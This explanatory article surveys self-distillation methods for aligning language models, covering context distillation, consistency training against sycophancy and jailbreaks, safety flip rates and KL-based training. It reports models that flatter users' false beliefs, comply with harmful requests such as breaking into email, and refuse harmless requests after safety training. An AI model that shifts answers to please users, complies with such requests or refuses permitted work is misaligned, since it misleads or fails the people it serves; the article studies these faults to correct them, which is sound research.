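# Aligning a language model to its own better behaviour by self-distillation, without reward models or human labels

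## What self-distillation replaces, and how it works

Self-distillation trains a language model on its own behaviour. A developer finds conditions where the model behaves well, records what it does, and trains it to do the same in conditions where it behaves worse. The method doesn't need a second model to score the answers or people to rank them.

A model asked "what is 2 + 2?", with 5 and 4 as the options, picks 4. The same model may pick 5 if the user adds that they like that answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built training data from pairs of prompts like these in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They had the model answer the question without the user's opinion (the clean prompt), then trained it to give the same answer when the opinion was included (the wrapped prompt). No one had to label the correct answer, because the model's own response to the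 clean prompt served as the training target.

The procedure comes from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), which gives an example of a fault that is harder to catch. On a neutral multiple-choice question about an oil spill, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil makes nutrients scarcer for plants, and chose A. When the prompt hinted at B, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients on balance. Each argument seems plausible on its own, so a person who saw only the second might easily accept it. The usual way of correcting models relies on people's judgements of single answers, so it can miss this fault.

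### Preference labels and reward models

A language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After only its first stage of training, a model continues text plausibly, which is different from answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted one such model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

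Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which makes similar text more probable. Someone has to supply those texts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less work from people, who only compare answers. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, developers first fine-tune a model to respond to requests. People then read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these marks, called preference labels, by giving each answer a score $r$. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

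Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, so truthfulness raises a response's score only to the extent that raters prefer it.

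Cost is the most obvious reason to replace human preference labels. Lambert estimates that a single label costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and considers a contract of about half a million dollars small. But cost alone is a weak argument for self-distillation, because a strong model can supply a comparison for under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and that switching to a model's labels leaves little noise but adds bias.

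Errors in human labels are a better reason to replace them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how raters tire, disagree, and tend to prefer answers that are long or confidently wrong. On some questions, no single preference is correct. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% and 48% of the labels are wrong in two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, compared with less than 4% in a third, HelpSteer. Random labels would be wrong half the time, so the 48% estimate probably counts a good deal of honest disagreement as error. Still, the estimates differ so much between datasets that a developer cannot assume a given set of labels is clean.

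Random mistakes tend to wash out with enough data. A leaning that many raters share does not, and training can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens for sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want. RLHF usually maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal solution to that problem is

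$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes for reward. Any trait that goes with high scores among the starting model's answers therefore becomes more common. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction. At $\beta = 1$ the share of endorsements rises to 54%, and at $\beta = 2$ to 76%. A model that starts at 1% climbs only to about 3% at $\beta = 1$, so the damage falls mostly on questions where the model was already wavering. In their experiments Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

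A developer could avoid reward models by fine-tuning on a fixed collection of good answers, but Irpan and colleagues object that such collections go stale in two ways. When the developer's guidelines change, training on the old answers still teaches the old policy. When the answers come from an older, weaker model, training on them makes the new model weaker. The second effect showed up clearly in their work on sycophancy but only sometimes in their work on refusals, while the first hardly needs an experiment to establish. Answers that the current model has just produced reflect the policy it follows now.

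### One model in two roles

Distillation means training one model (the student) to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is a student that takes less compute to run and performs nearly as well. The student can learn from the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, which carries more information than the single token the teacher wrote. For example, if one teacher puts 90% on "4" and 10% on "5", and another puts only 51% on "4", both may write "4", but their distributions give the student different training targets.

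The usual measure of the gap between the two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes $z$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives 90% to "4" and 10% to "5", and a student swayed by a hint gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence from teacher to student is $0.9\log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.6)$, or about 0.55 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives about 0.75. The results differ because the measure weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution, so a developer has to choose which direction to use.

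Lambert shows that when the teacher stays fixed and supplies the training text, minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, the standard fine-tuning loss. Training on answers sampled from the teacher, as in the 2 + 2 case, therefore has the same objective but provides less information per token.

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. As *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) defines it, the two differ in their input, and the teacher typically has information that the student lacks. This extra input, called the teacher context, may be a page of principles, a hint or a full solution. The sum with the user's opinion is a slightly unusual case, because the teacher sees less than the student and does better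 as a result.

### The first experiments

The method began as a way to save space in a model's context. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and made some progress by putting a long prompt before every conversation. Two of the researchers had written the prompt ad hoc. It contained 14 invented dialogues, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt took up some of the model's limited context and required extra computation in every conversation.

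Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would not have had the same effect, and the researchers give a neat demonstration of why. A model that has the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that lists of counting numbers are common, and has no reason to start at 64. What they wanted to keep was the model's behaviour given the prompt. They called their solution context distillation, and trained the weights $\theta$ to minimise

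$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the initial model, $C$ the prompt, and $X$ ordinary text, half of it from general training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In practice they stored the prompted model's 50 most probable tokens at each position and lumped the rest together. The teacher was always their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, so only the largest student was strictly learning from itself.

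On many tests, though not all, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, including on roughly 200 comparisons the researchers had written about helpfulness, honesty, harm and other behaviour. Scores on the harm questions improved even though no dialogue in the prompt showed the assistant refusing anything. Toxic language fell by similar amounts under both methods, but the comparison with the plain model overstates the benefit because only the prompted and distilled models were also asked for a non-toxic completion. Contractors who chatted with the models preferred the prompted version over the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence that distillation lost something.

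Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, developed the technique into a general learning method. Their teacher could use task instructions, solved examples, or written working, while the student received a much shorter prompt and learned to produce the final answer directly.

| What the teacher had and the student lacked | Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
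|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions with examples | Ten language tasks, overlap with reference answers (Rouge-L) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Written-out working | Addition of up to eight digits, % correct | 0 | 95 | 93 |
| Four solved examples | Turning questions into database queries, % exact match | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| Eight solved examples | The same | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

On the database task, fine-tuning directly on the same examples reached only 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight, so the model learned more by reading the examples first and then imitating itself. The addition result is the most striking, but it relied on outside data, because the teacher could write out its working only after the researchers had fine-tuned it on 500 worked sums. When they tried to teach the same skill to a larger general-purpose model, its accuracy on direct addition rose from 1% to just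 17%.

Snell and colleagues treat the teacher's performance as, in general, an upper bound on the student's. A smaller experiment of theirs supports this. They added explanations of why answers were right or wrong to the teacher's prompt and tested the effect on ten tasks. The explanations did not help the teacher on every task, and the student tended to improve on the tasks where they did (a correlation of 0.75).

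Both early teams kept the teacher fixed and used no reward for task success. Dilkes and colleagues describe later methods as differing in whether the teacher or the student writes the training text, and in whether they also use a reward. Lambert reports that Cursor used the technique, alongside other training signals, for its commercial coding model Composer 2.5. Lambert says a reviewing step spotted common bugs in the model's work and inserted hints, and the model was then trained to behave without the hints more as it did with them.

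### Two senses of "calibrated"

People who use these methods for alignment often want calibrated behaviour, which can mean two things. The first is that the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Askell and colleagues define a calibrated model this way, as one that "should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence". The second is that the model should change its answer when the evidence changes, but not when the user merely insists, flatters or rephrases.

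A model can be immune to pressure and still badly misjudge how much it knows. For example, it might tell everyone who asks, with 95% confidence, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Testing stated confidence requires knowing which answers were right, whereas testing for pressure only requires asking the question with and without the hint and comparing the answers. Chua and colleagues could therefore train on the model's neutral reasoning without judging whether it was true. A model can also become too resistant to what users say. A user who says "I like 5" has offered no evidence, but one who points out a mistake in the working has, and Irpan and colleagues warn that their training might teach a model to ignore too much of what it is told.

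The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Where it does not, the same training can make it consistently unsafe. To prevent this, they kept only prompts on which the model's behaviour was already safe. People still had to guide the choice of prompts, the ways of wrapping them and the design of the filters. Instead of ranking answers, people now choose the conditions under which the model's answers are worth copying. The case for self-distillation therefore depends on judging when a model's own behaviour is good enough to be its training target, which the training procedure cannot do by itself.

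## Choosing the better conditions and testing that they help

The teacher and the student in self-distillation start with the same weights, so whatever the student learns has to come from the difference between their inputs. A developer chooses that difference before training starts and can test it then with little compute, because the teacher is the model before this training, given a different prompt.

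### Where a better condition can come from

A condition can add information, remove a distortion or add computation. These pairs of prompts are typical:

| What the condition does | Student's prompt | Teacher's prompt | Source of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds information | A competition maths problem | The same problem, followed by a worked solution | The dataset, or the stronger model that wrote its solutions |
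| Removes a distortion | "I'm sure you can see the Great Wall from the Moon. Can you?" | "Can you see the Great Wall from the Moon?" | The developer, who knows that the opinion is no evidence |
| Adds computation | A long addition, with only the total as the answer | The same addition, with the working written out first | The model itself, which spends more tokens |

Most recent work gives the teacher extra information. The teacher may see solutions, principles, an error message or, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes, hindsight about the model's own failures.

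It is easy to lose track of who supplied the teacher's extra information. One safety experiment puts the sentence "This prompt contains a harmful request" in front of the teacher's prompt. That judgement comes from the dataset, whose prompts were already sorted into harmful and harmless, and not from the model.

Removing a distortion, as Irpan and colleagues do, requires less of the developer, who only has to know which part of the prompt should make no difference, such as the user's opinion or a fictional story surrounding a dangerous request. But if the opinion comes with a good argument, cutting it removes useful information from the teacher's prompt that remains in the student's.

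Giving the teacher more computation, as Snell and colleagues do in their addition experiment, requires no new information in its prompt. Other researchers sample many answers to a question and give the teacher the most common one as context.

A newer variant uses models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, that can either answer directly or reason at length first (thinking mode). The student answers directly, and the teacher, set to thinking mode, assigns probabilities to the student's tokens without writing any reasoning of its own. The teacher processes the student's text as if it were reasoning, so it favours habits typical of reasoning. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 this way. The models' direct answers grew from about 5,500 tokens to 14,100 on average, and accuracy on competition maths rose from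 15.8% to 19.6%. In the middle-sized model, the share of direct answers containing the word "wait" rose from 32% to 47%.

The teacher in that experiment also had a full solution in its context, so it had both extra information and thinking mode. Many published experiments combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

### Testing that the teacher is better

Extra context nearly always changes what a model writes, but not always for the better. If the teacher were told to answer in rhyme, for example, a student trained on its answers would learn to rhyme. For the training to fix a fault, the teacher has to do better on the cases where the student fails, because it can at best match the student where the student is already right.

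An average score doesn't show how many answers a hint spoiled. Suppose the student answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the teacher, given a hint, answers 65 correctly. The hint may have fixed five answers and spoiled none, or fixed 25 and spoiled 20. In the second case, the student would also learn from the 20 spoiled answers.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, count the fixed answers directly. Their setting is harmful requests, where no reference solution exists. For a context $c$, they define the teacher flip rate as

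$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{1}{|Q_h|}\sum_{q \in Q_h} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(q)\ \text{is unsafe and}\ f(c,q)\ \text{is safe}\,\big]$$

Here $Q_h$ is a set of harmful requests, $f(q)$ is the untrained model's answer to request $q$, and $f(c,q)$ is its answer with the context $c$ added. The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each input has one answer.

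For example, suppose a model answers 120 of 200 harmful requests unsafely. Adding the context makes 90 of those 120 answers safe and 6 of the other 80 unsafe. The flip rate is 90/200, or 45%, and the six answers that became unsafe do not lower it. The rate cannot exceed the share of requests the model answered unsafely without the context, which is 60% here. A low rate can therefore mean that the context is weak or that the model was already fairly safe. Dividing by the 120 unsafe answers instead, which gives 75%, would distinguish these cases.

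To test the measure, Fu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions that varied in strength, length, framing, detail and style of refusal. They picked three, with low, medium and high flip rates, and trained three small models on each. The weakest reads "As a responsible model, never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently." The strictest allows only refusal and rules out partial help, academic discussion and safer alternatives.

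| Model | Flip rate, % | Harmful answers after training, % (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused after training, % (WildBenign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.3 | 11.4 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 77.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.0 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.3 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9.0 | 75.8 | 4.1 |
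| R1-Distill-1.5B | 35.0 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 54.3 | 34.7 | 16.5 |

Within each model, harmful behaviour after training fell every time the flip rate rose, over a range from 9% to 78%. This is encouraging, but the nine rows are weaker evidence than they appear. For any one model, three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. All three models were also trained on the same three instructions, and none was trained on the other 27.

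The last column is less encouraging. Refusals of harmless requests rise clearly from the weakest instruction to the other two, although Fu and colleagues state that they did not increase with the flip rate. The numbers also vary a lot with the mix of training data. The flip rate cannot detect excessive refusal because it is measured only on harmful requests, so a teacher that refused everything would get the highest possible score. Fu and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the teacher a different instruction on harmless prompts, telling it to help. A developer who relies on the flip rate should also count how often the context turns a good answer to a harmless request into a refusal.

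Fu and colleagues use Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, both to make this count and to measure harm after training. If the classifier mistakes some harmful answers for safe ones, a context that produces such answers will look good both before and after training. The reported rates also need care, because the best flip rate for Qwen3-1.7B is 66%, while the paper elsewhere gives 63% as the untrained model's share of unsafe answers on the same benchmark. These figures cannot describe the same set of answers, so they probably come from different settings.

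### What a worked solution adds

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked against an answer key, and in 2026 several teams used this to find out what the teacher's context contributes. They mostly study on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes an answer after seeing only the problem. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model that also sees a solution, then computes probabilities at each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student improves, the natural explanation is that the solution's content reached it through the teacher. Testing this requires a control student whose teacher saw no solution.

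Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, built such a control. They took 5,319 problems and wrote up the solution to each in six ways, from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete record of the reasoning (4,916 tokens). All six versions ended in the same answer. During training, the teacher was in thinking mode and the student answered directly. The researchers then tested the student in thinking mode on 384 new problems.

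Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 percentage points when its teacher was given no solution, and 1.7 when the teacher was given the answer to a different problem. It gained 2.4 with either the correct answer or the complete reasoning, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution added 1.3 points compared with no solution, but even that difference was not statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for six comparisons. The gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time when it could think first. This pattern fits a student getting better at using reasoning it already had.

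The solution's effect was clearer in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. Halfway through training, distillation with the complete reasoning scored 2.0 points higher than distillation without it. By the end, however, the students scored below the untrained model, and the complete reasoning only made the drop smaller. In both models, distillation lowered scores instead of raising them when the student wrote long reasoning during training rather than short direct answers, even though the problems and solutions were the same.

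Li and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. When a thinking teacher that had the full solution supervised a direct-answering student, average accuracy in thinking mode across three sizes of Qwen3 rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When the teacher had no solution, accuracy still reached 55.4%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the solution. When a direct-answering teacher supervised a thinking student, accuracy fell to 36.6%, even though the teacher had the full solution.

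They also tried giving the teacher incorrect answers. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to between 40.8% and 42.2% with incorrect ones. The reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every version, with correct or incorrect answers. Differences of a point or two mean little here, but Qwen's gains with incorrect answers make it hard to argue that the student was learning the answers.

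In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) removed the confusion over thinking mode by switching it off for both teacher and student in their two larger models. They then replaced the solution with a worked solution to a different problem and told the teacher that it was not a hint. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 28.5% to 45.0% with the right solution and to 55.8% with the unrelated one. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 23.2% to 30.8% with the right solution and to 31.5% with the unrelated one.

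The example did not need to vary or even be correct. Qwen3-4B reached 35.8% with a single worked algebra problem as the teacher's context throughout training, and 36.0% when that solution contained an error. But the example had to resemble the task. Physics problems lowered the model's score to 18.7%, below where it started, and the solution to 1 + 1 lowered it to 5.2%. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a serious worked solution leads the teacher to write in a useful way, which the student then learns.

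They trained each condition only once, so luck in training could account for some of the differences. When the teacher saw only the problem, as the student did, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Two identical copies with identical prompts would agree everywhere, leaving the student nothing to learn, so something other than the information given to the teacher must have caused the drop, perhaps the wording of the prompts or the training set-up. It may have affected the other conditions too. Li and colleagues also turned thinking mode off for both teacher and student and gave the teacher full solutions, and their Qwen3 models did not improve (15.8% before training, 15.2% after).

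These studies provide little evidence that students absorb the solutions their teachers see. Their results differ more on how much a solution helps in other ways, which seems to depend on the model, the mode and the length of training.

### How much of a solution to reveal

If the content of the solution matters so little, a short hint might work as well as a full derivation. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five contexts on about 29,000 problems in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*: the full solution, the name of a strategy, a general way of looking at the problem (the framing), its category, and the final answer alone. A much larger model wrote the strategy, framing and category hints from the full solutions. These hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions.

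| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three maths competitions. The smallest model did best with the full solution, and the two larger ones did best with a short hint. Tian and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can reconstruct a derivation from a short hint but a weak one cannot, and that a full solution restricts the stronger model to one particular derivation.

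The margins are small, and each figure uses the best of eight checkpoints (saved stages of training) for each competition, which raises the scores of every condition. Tian and colleagues therefore repeated three of the conditions with different random seeds. On average, the framing beat the full solution by 0.7 points in the 4B model and 0.3 points in the 8B model, while the category beat it by 1.0 and 0.5 points. Neither had an advantage in the smallest model. No single context was consistently best across four other tests of reasoning and knowledge. Short hints are therefore worth trying, but developers have to find the best one by experiment.

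The study also tested choosing the context that moves the teacher furthest from the student, but this did not reliably identify the best one. Before training, the full solution produced the largest KL divergence between the two at every model size, yet it was not the best context for either of the larger models. The divergence measures how much the teacher's predictions change, not whether they improve.

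### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

Another weakness of a full solution is that it was written without reference to the student's attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared full solutions with feedback on the attempt itself. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and a larger model, QwQ-32B, was the critic. The critic read the student's answer alongside the reference solution, copied out the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step, and continued from there in the student's notation. The teacher then saw this corrected version instead of the reference solution.

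On 30 test problems, student models trained with the reference solution answered correctly 30.6% of the time, and those trained with step-by-step feedback did so 35.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only rewarded correct final answers reached 19.7%. When each model answered twelve times and the majority answer counted, the students trained with feedback scored 56.7% and those trained with the reference solution scored 43.3%. The size of this advantage is uncertain because it amounts to only four problems and Kara and Ersoy used the best checkpoint for each score.

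Their explanation for it is more convincing, because they could watch it happen token by token. For each token $y_t$ that the student wrote, they compared its probability with and without the teacher's context $c$:

$$A_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive value makes the token more likely after training, and a negative value makes it less likely. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 60%, the value is +0.18. If the teacher gives it 5%, the value is −2.3.

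In the plotted examples, the values were negative almost everywhere when the teacher was given the reference solution, even if the student's answer was entirely correct. The reference used different notation and a different route, so the teacher favoured different words, and the training signal penalised differences in style as well as mistakes. With step-by-step feedback, the values were positive along the correct steps and dropped sharply at the mistake.

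This only worked when the critic repeated correct steps and corrected wrong ones without quoting them. If the critic wrote that a step was correct without repeating it, the teacher drifted towards other wordings and the values turned negative again. If the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the mistake. Kara and Ersoy think both effects occur because language models tend to continue a passage the way it continued earlier in the context.

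The critic was about 19 times the size of the student and could see the reference solution, so this version of self-distillation depends heavily on outside help. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got aligned feedback from the model itself. They trained agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns by calling software tools. After each attempt, the same model read the whole record, including whether the task had succeeded, and wrote a short diagnosis of each turn. At each turn, the teacher saw that turn's diagnosis but none of the later actions.

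| Teacher's context | Customer service tasks, % completed | Online shopping tasks, % completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| A full successful demonstration | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| The tool's response to the action | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| A diagnosis of the turn, with the response and the outcome | 34.9 | 68.8 |

Training with the demonstration, the agent's equivalent of a reference solution, left the student worse than it was before training. Liu and colleagues argue that the teacher rewarded actions for matching the demonstration, whether or not they made sense at that point in the student's own attempt.

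One example shows why a diagnosis did better than the tool's raw response. An agent had to look up a customer, invented a name instead of asking for it, and got back the message "user not found". A teacher given only this message mainly lowered the probability of the invented name, while a teacher given the diagnosis lowered the probability of searching by name at all. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, the share of the KL-based training signal that fell on the tool's name was 2.2% with the raw response and 37.6% with the diagnosis.

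One of the researchers checked 75 of the model's diagnoses by hand and judged about a third to be wrong or useless. Using the diagnoses as context limits the harm, since the student never has to imitate them. When Liu and colleagues trained the model directly on the corrected actions it had proposed, it completed only 29.1% of the customer service tasks.

### Making the choice

These results suggest an order of work for a developer with a particular fault to correct:

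1. Collect cases where the model shows the fault, and similar cases where it behaves well.
2. Look first for a distortion to remove, then for a way to add computation, and only then for information to add. Each step tends to bring in more judgement from outside the model.
3. Run the untrained model with and without the new condition on both sets of cases. Count the answers it fixes and the answers it spoils, and check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.
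4. If the condition adds information, try short hints and feedback on the student's own attempt before full solutions. A teacher that can see the answer may also pass on confidence that the student has no grounds for.
5. Train a second student whose teacher lacks the added information but is otherwise the same, and compare the two.

Some conditions can be ruled out before the last step. One bad sign is a teacher that hardly differs from the student. Li and colleagues found that across ten models, when the teacher was given only the final answer, its most likely next token matched the student's at 98% of positions. In the five models they trained this way, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on how much text the student wrote.

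A large gap can be just as bad if it only reflects style. When Li and colleagues added a long record of reasoning to the full solution, the KL divergence for Qwen3-1.7B at the start of training rose from 0.14 to 0.22, and accuracy after training fell from 35.3% to 30.8%. A developer can look for this problem by having the teacher score answers whose correctness is already known. If the teacher lowers the probability of correct and incorrect answers alike, the gap probably comes from the wording. Zhang and colleagues measured this comparison and found that it depends on what the student writes. With the complete reasoning, the teacher favoured correct answers when the student answered directly, but incorrect ones when the student reasoned at length. The check therefore has to use the kind of text the student will produce in training.

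The last sign is a flip rate near zero under every condition the developer can think of. Fu and colleagues warn that their method needs a model that can already recognise and refuse harmful requests, and Liu and colleagues claim no benefit for a model that cannot diagnose its own failure even afterwards. In such cases the model has no better behaviour of its own to copy, so the developer has to get it from another source, as Snell and colleagues had to for addition.

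## Training the model to match its better behaviour

Once a developer has a context that improves the teacher, they have to train the student to show the same improvement on prompts without that context. The two ways to do this differ in the source of the text that the student learns from.

For example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's email account. Given only the request, the model complies with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.3. When a page of safety principles precedes the request, it complies with probability 0.1 and refuses with probability 0.9. The student sees only the request, while the teacher also sees the principles. The aim is to train the student to refuse with probability 0.9 as well. To keep the arithmetic short, each answer counts as a single token, so there are only two outcomes.

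### Training on the teacher's text

In off-policy training, the teacher writes and the student imitates:

1. The developer gives the starting model the principles $c$ and the request $x$, and samples an answer $y$. About nine answers in ten are refusals.
2. The developer removes the principles and keeps the request and the answer as a training pair.
3. Training makes that answer more probable after the bare request.

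Writing $p_0$ for the starting model and $p_\theta$ for the student, the loss is

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x, c)}\Big[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers the teacher writes. Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence from teacher to student, so it is lowest when the student refuses exactly 90% of the time. The one answer in ten that complies is training data too, unless the developer filters it out.

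The developer can also store the teacher's probabilities and train the student to match them, as Askell and colleagues did. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field by Robert and Qader (2026), shows that the gradient on each logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example, that difference is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for complying and 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 for refusing, so training lowers the logit for complying and raises the logit for refusing. A step of size one on the logits themselves would raise refusals from 30% to 59%. Real training takes much smaller steps because it adjusts weights that also affect every other request.

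This loop's weakness shows up in longer answers. Suppose the trained student still sometimes begins with "Sure, the first step is". The teacher hardly ever wrote that opening, so the training text has few examples of how to continue from it, and one bad token can lead to a bad answer.

### Training on the student's text

In on-policy training, the student writes and the teacher scores:

1. The student receives the bare request and writes an answer. At the start it complies seven times in ten.
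2. The teacher reads the same answer with the principles in front of the request. It writes nothing, but computes the probabilities it would give to the next token at each position. It can do this for all positions at once, which is much faster than writing.
3. The developer measures the gap between the two distributions at each position and averages over the answer.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the gap. The student then writes new answers, and the loop repeats.

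The loss is

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher, $|y|$ is the length of the answer and $D$ is a divergence, usually KL in one direction or the other. If the student begins with "Sure, the first step is", the teacher's next-token probabilities may favour breaking off, and the student can learn to recover from its own bad start.

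In both loops, training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed numbers. A frozen teacher is fixed anyway, but some methods use the current weights for both teacher and student. If the teacher's probabilities weren't held fixed in those methods, the loss in the example could reach zero either because the student came to refuse 90% of the time or because the teacher came to comply 70% of the time, even with the principles. The second outcome would destroy the behaviour that the developer wanted to copy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a "stop-gradient", which prevents the calculation from adjusting weights through the teacher's side of the comparison. A teacher that shares the student's weights still changes after each step, but only as a side effect of training the student.

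### What each direction of KL penalises

In the example, the KL divergence from teacher to student (forward KL) is

$$0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.3} \approx 0.79$$

and from student to teacher (reverse KL) it is

$$0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.1} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 1.03$$

both in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Forward KL weights each outcome by the teacher's probability, so its largest term here comes from the refusals that the student fails to give. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so its largest term comes from complying, which the student does often and the teacher seldom.

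The difference matters more when there are several good answers. Suppose half of the teacher's refusals are brief and half also suggest a legitimate alternative, such as contacting the email provider.

| | Complies | Refuses briefly | Refuses and suggests an alternative | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
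| A student that nearly always refuses briefly | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.70 |

The student in the last row is twice as far from the teacher as the untrained student by forward KL, because it has almost stopped giving the more helpful refusal. It is closer than the untrained student by reverse KL, because it rarely does anything the teacher would not do. A developer might prefer reverse KL mainly to avoid harmful answers, or forward KL to keep the full range of good ones.

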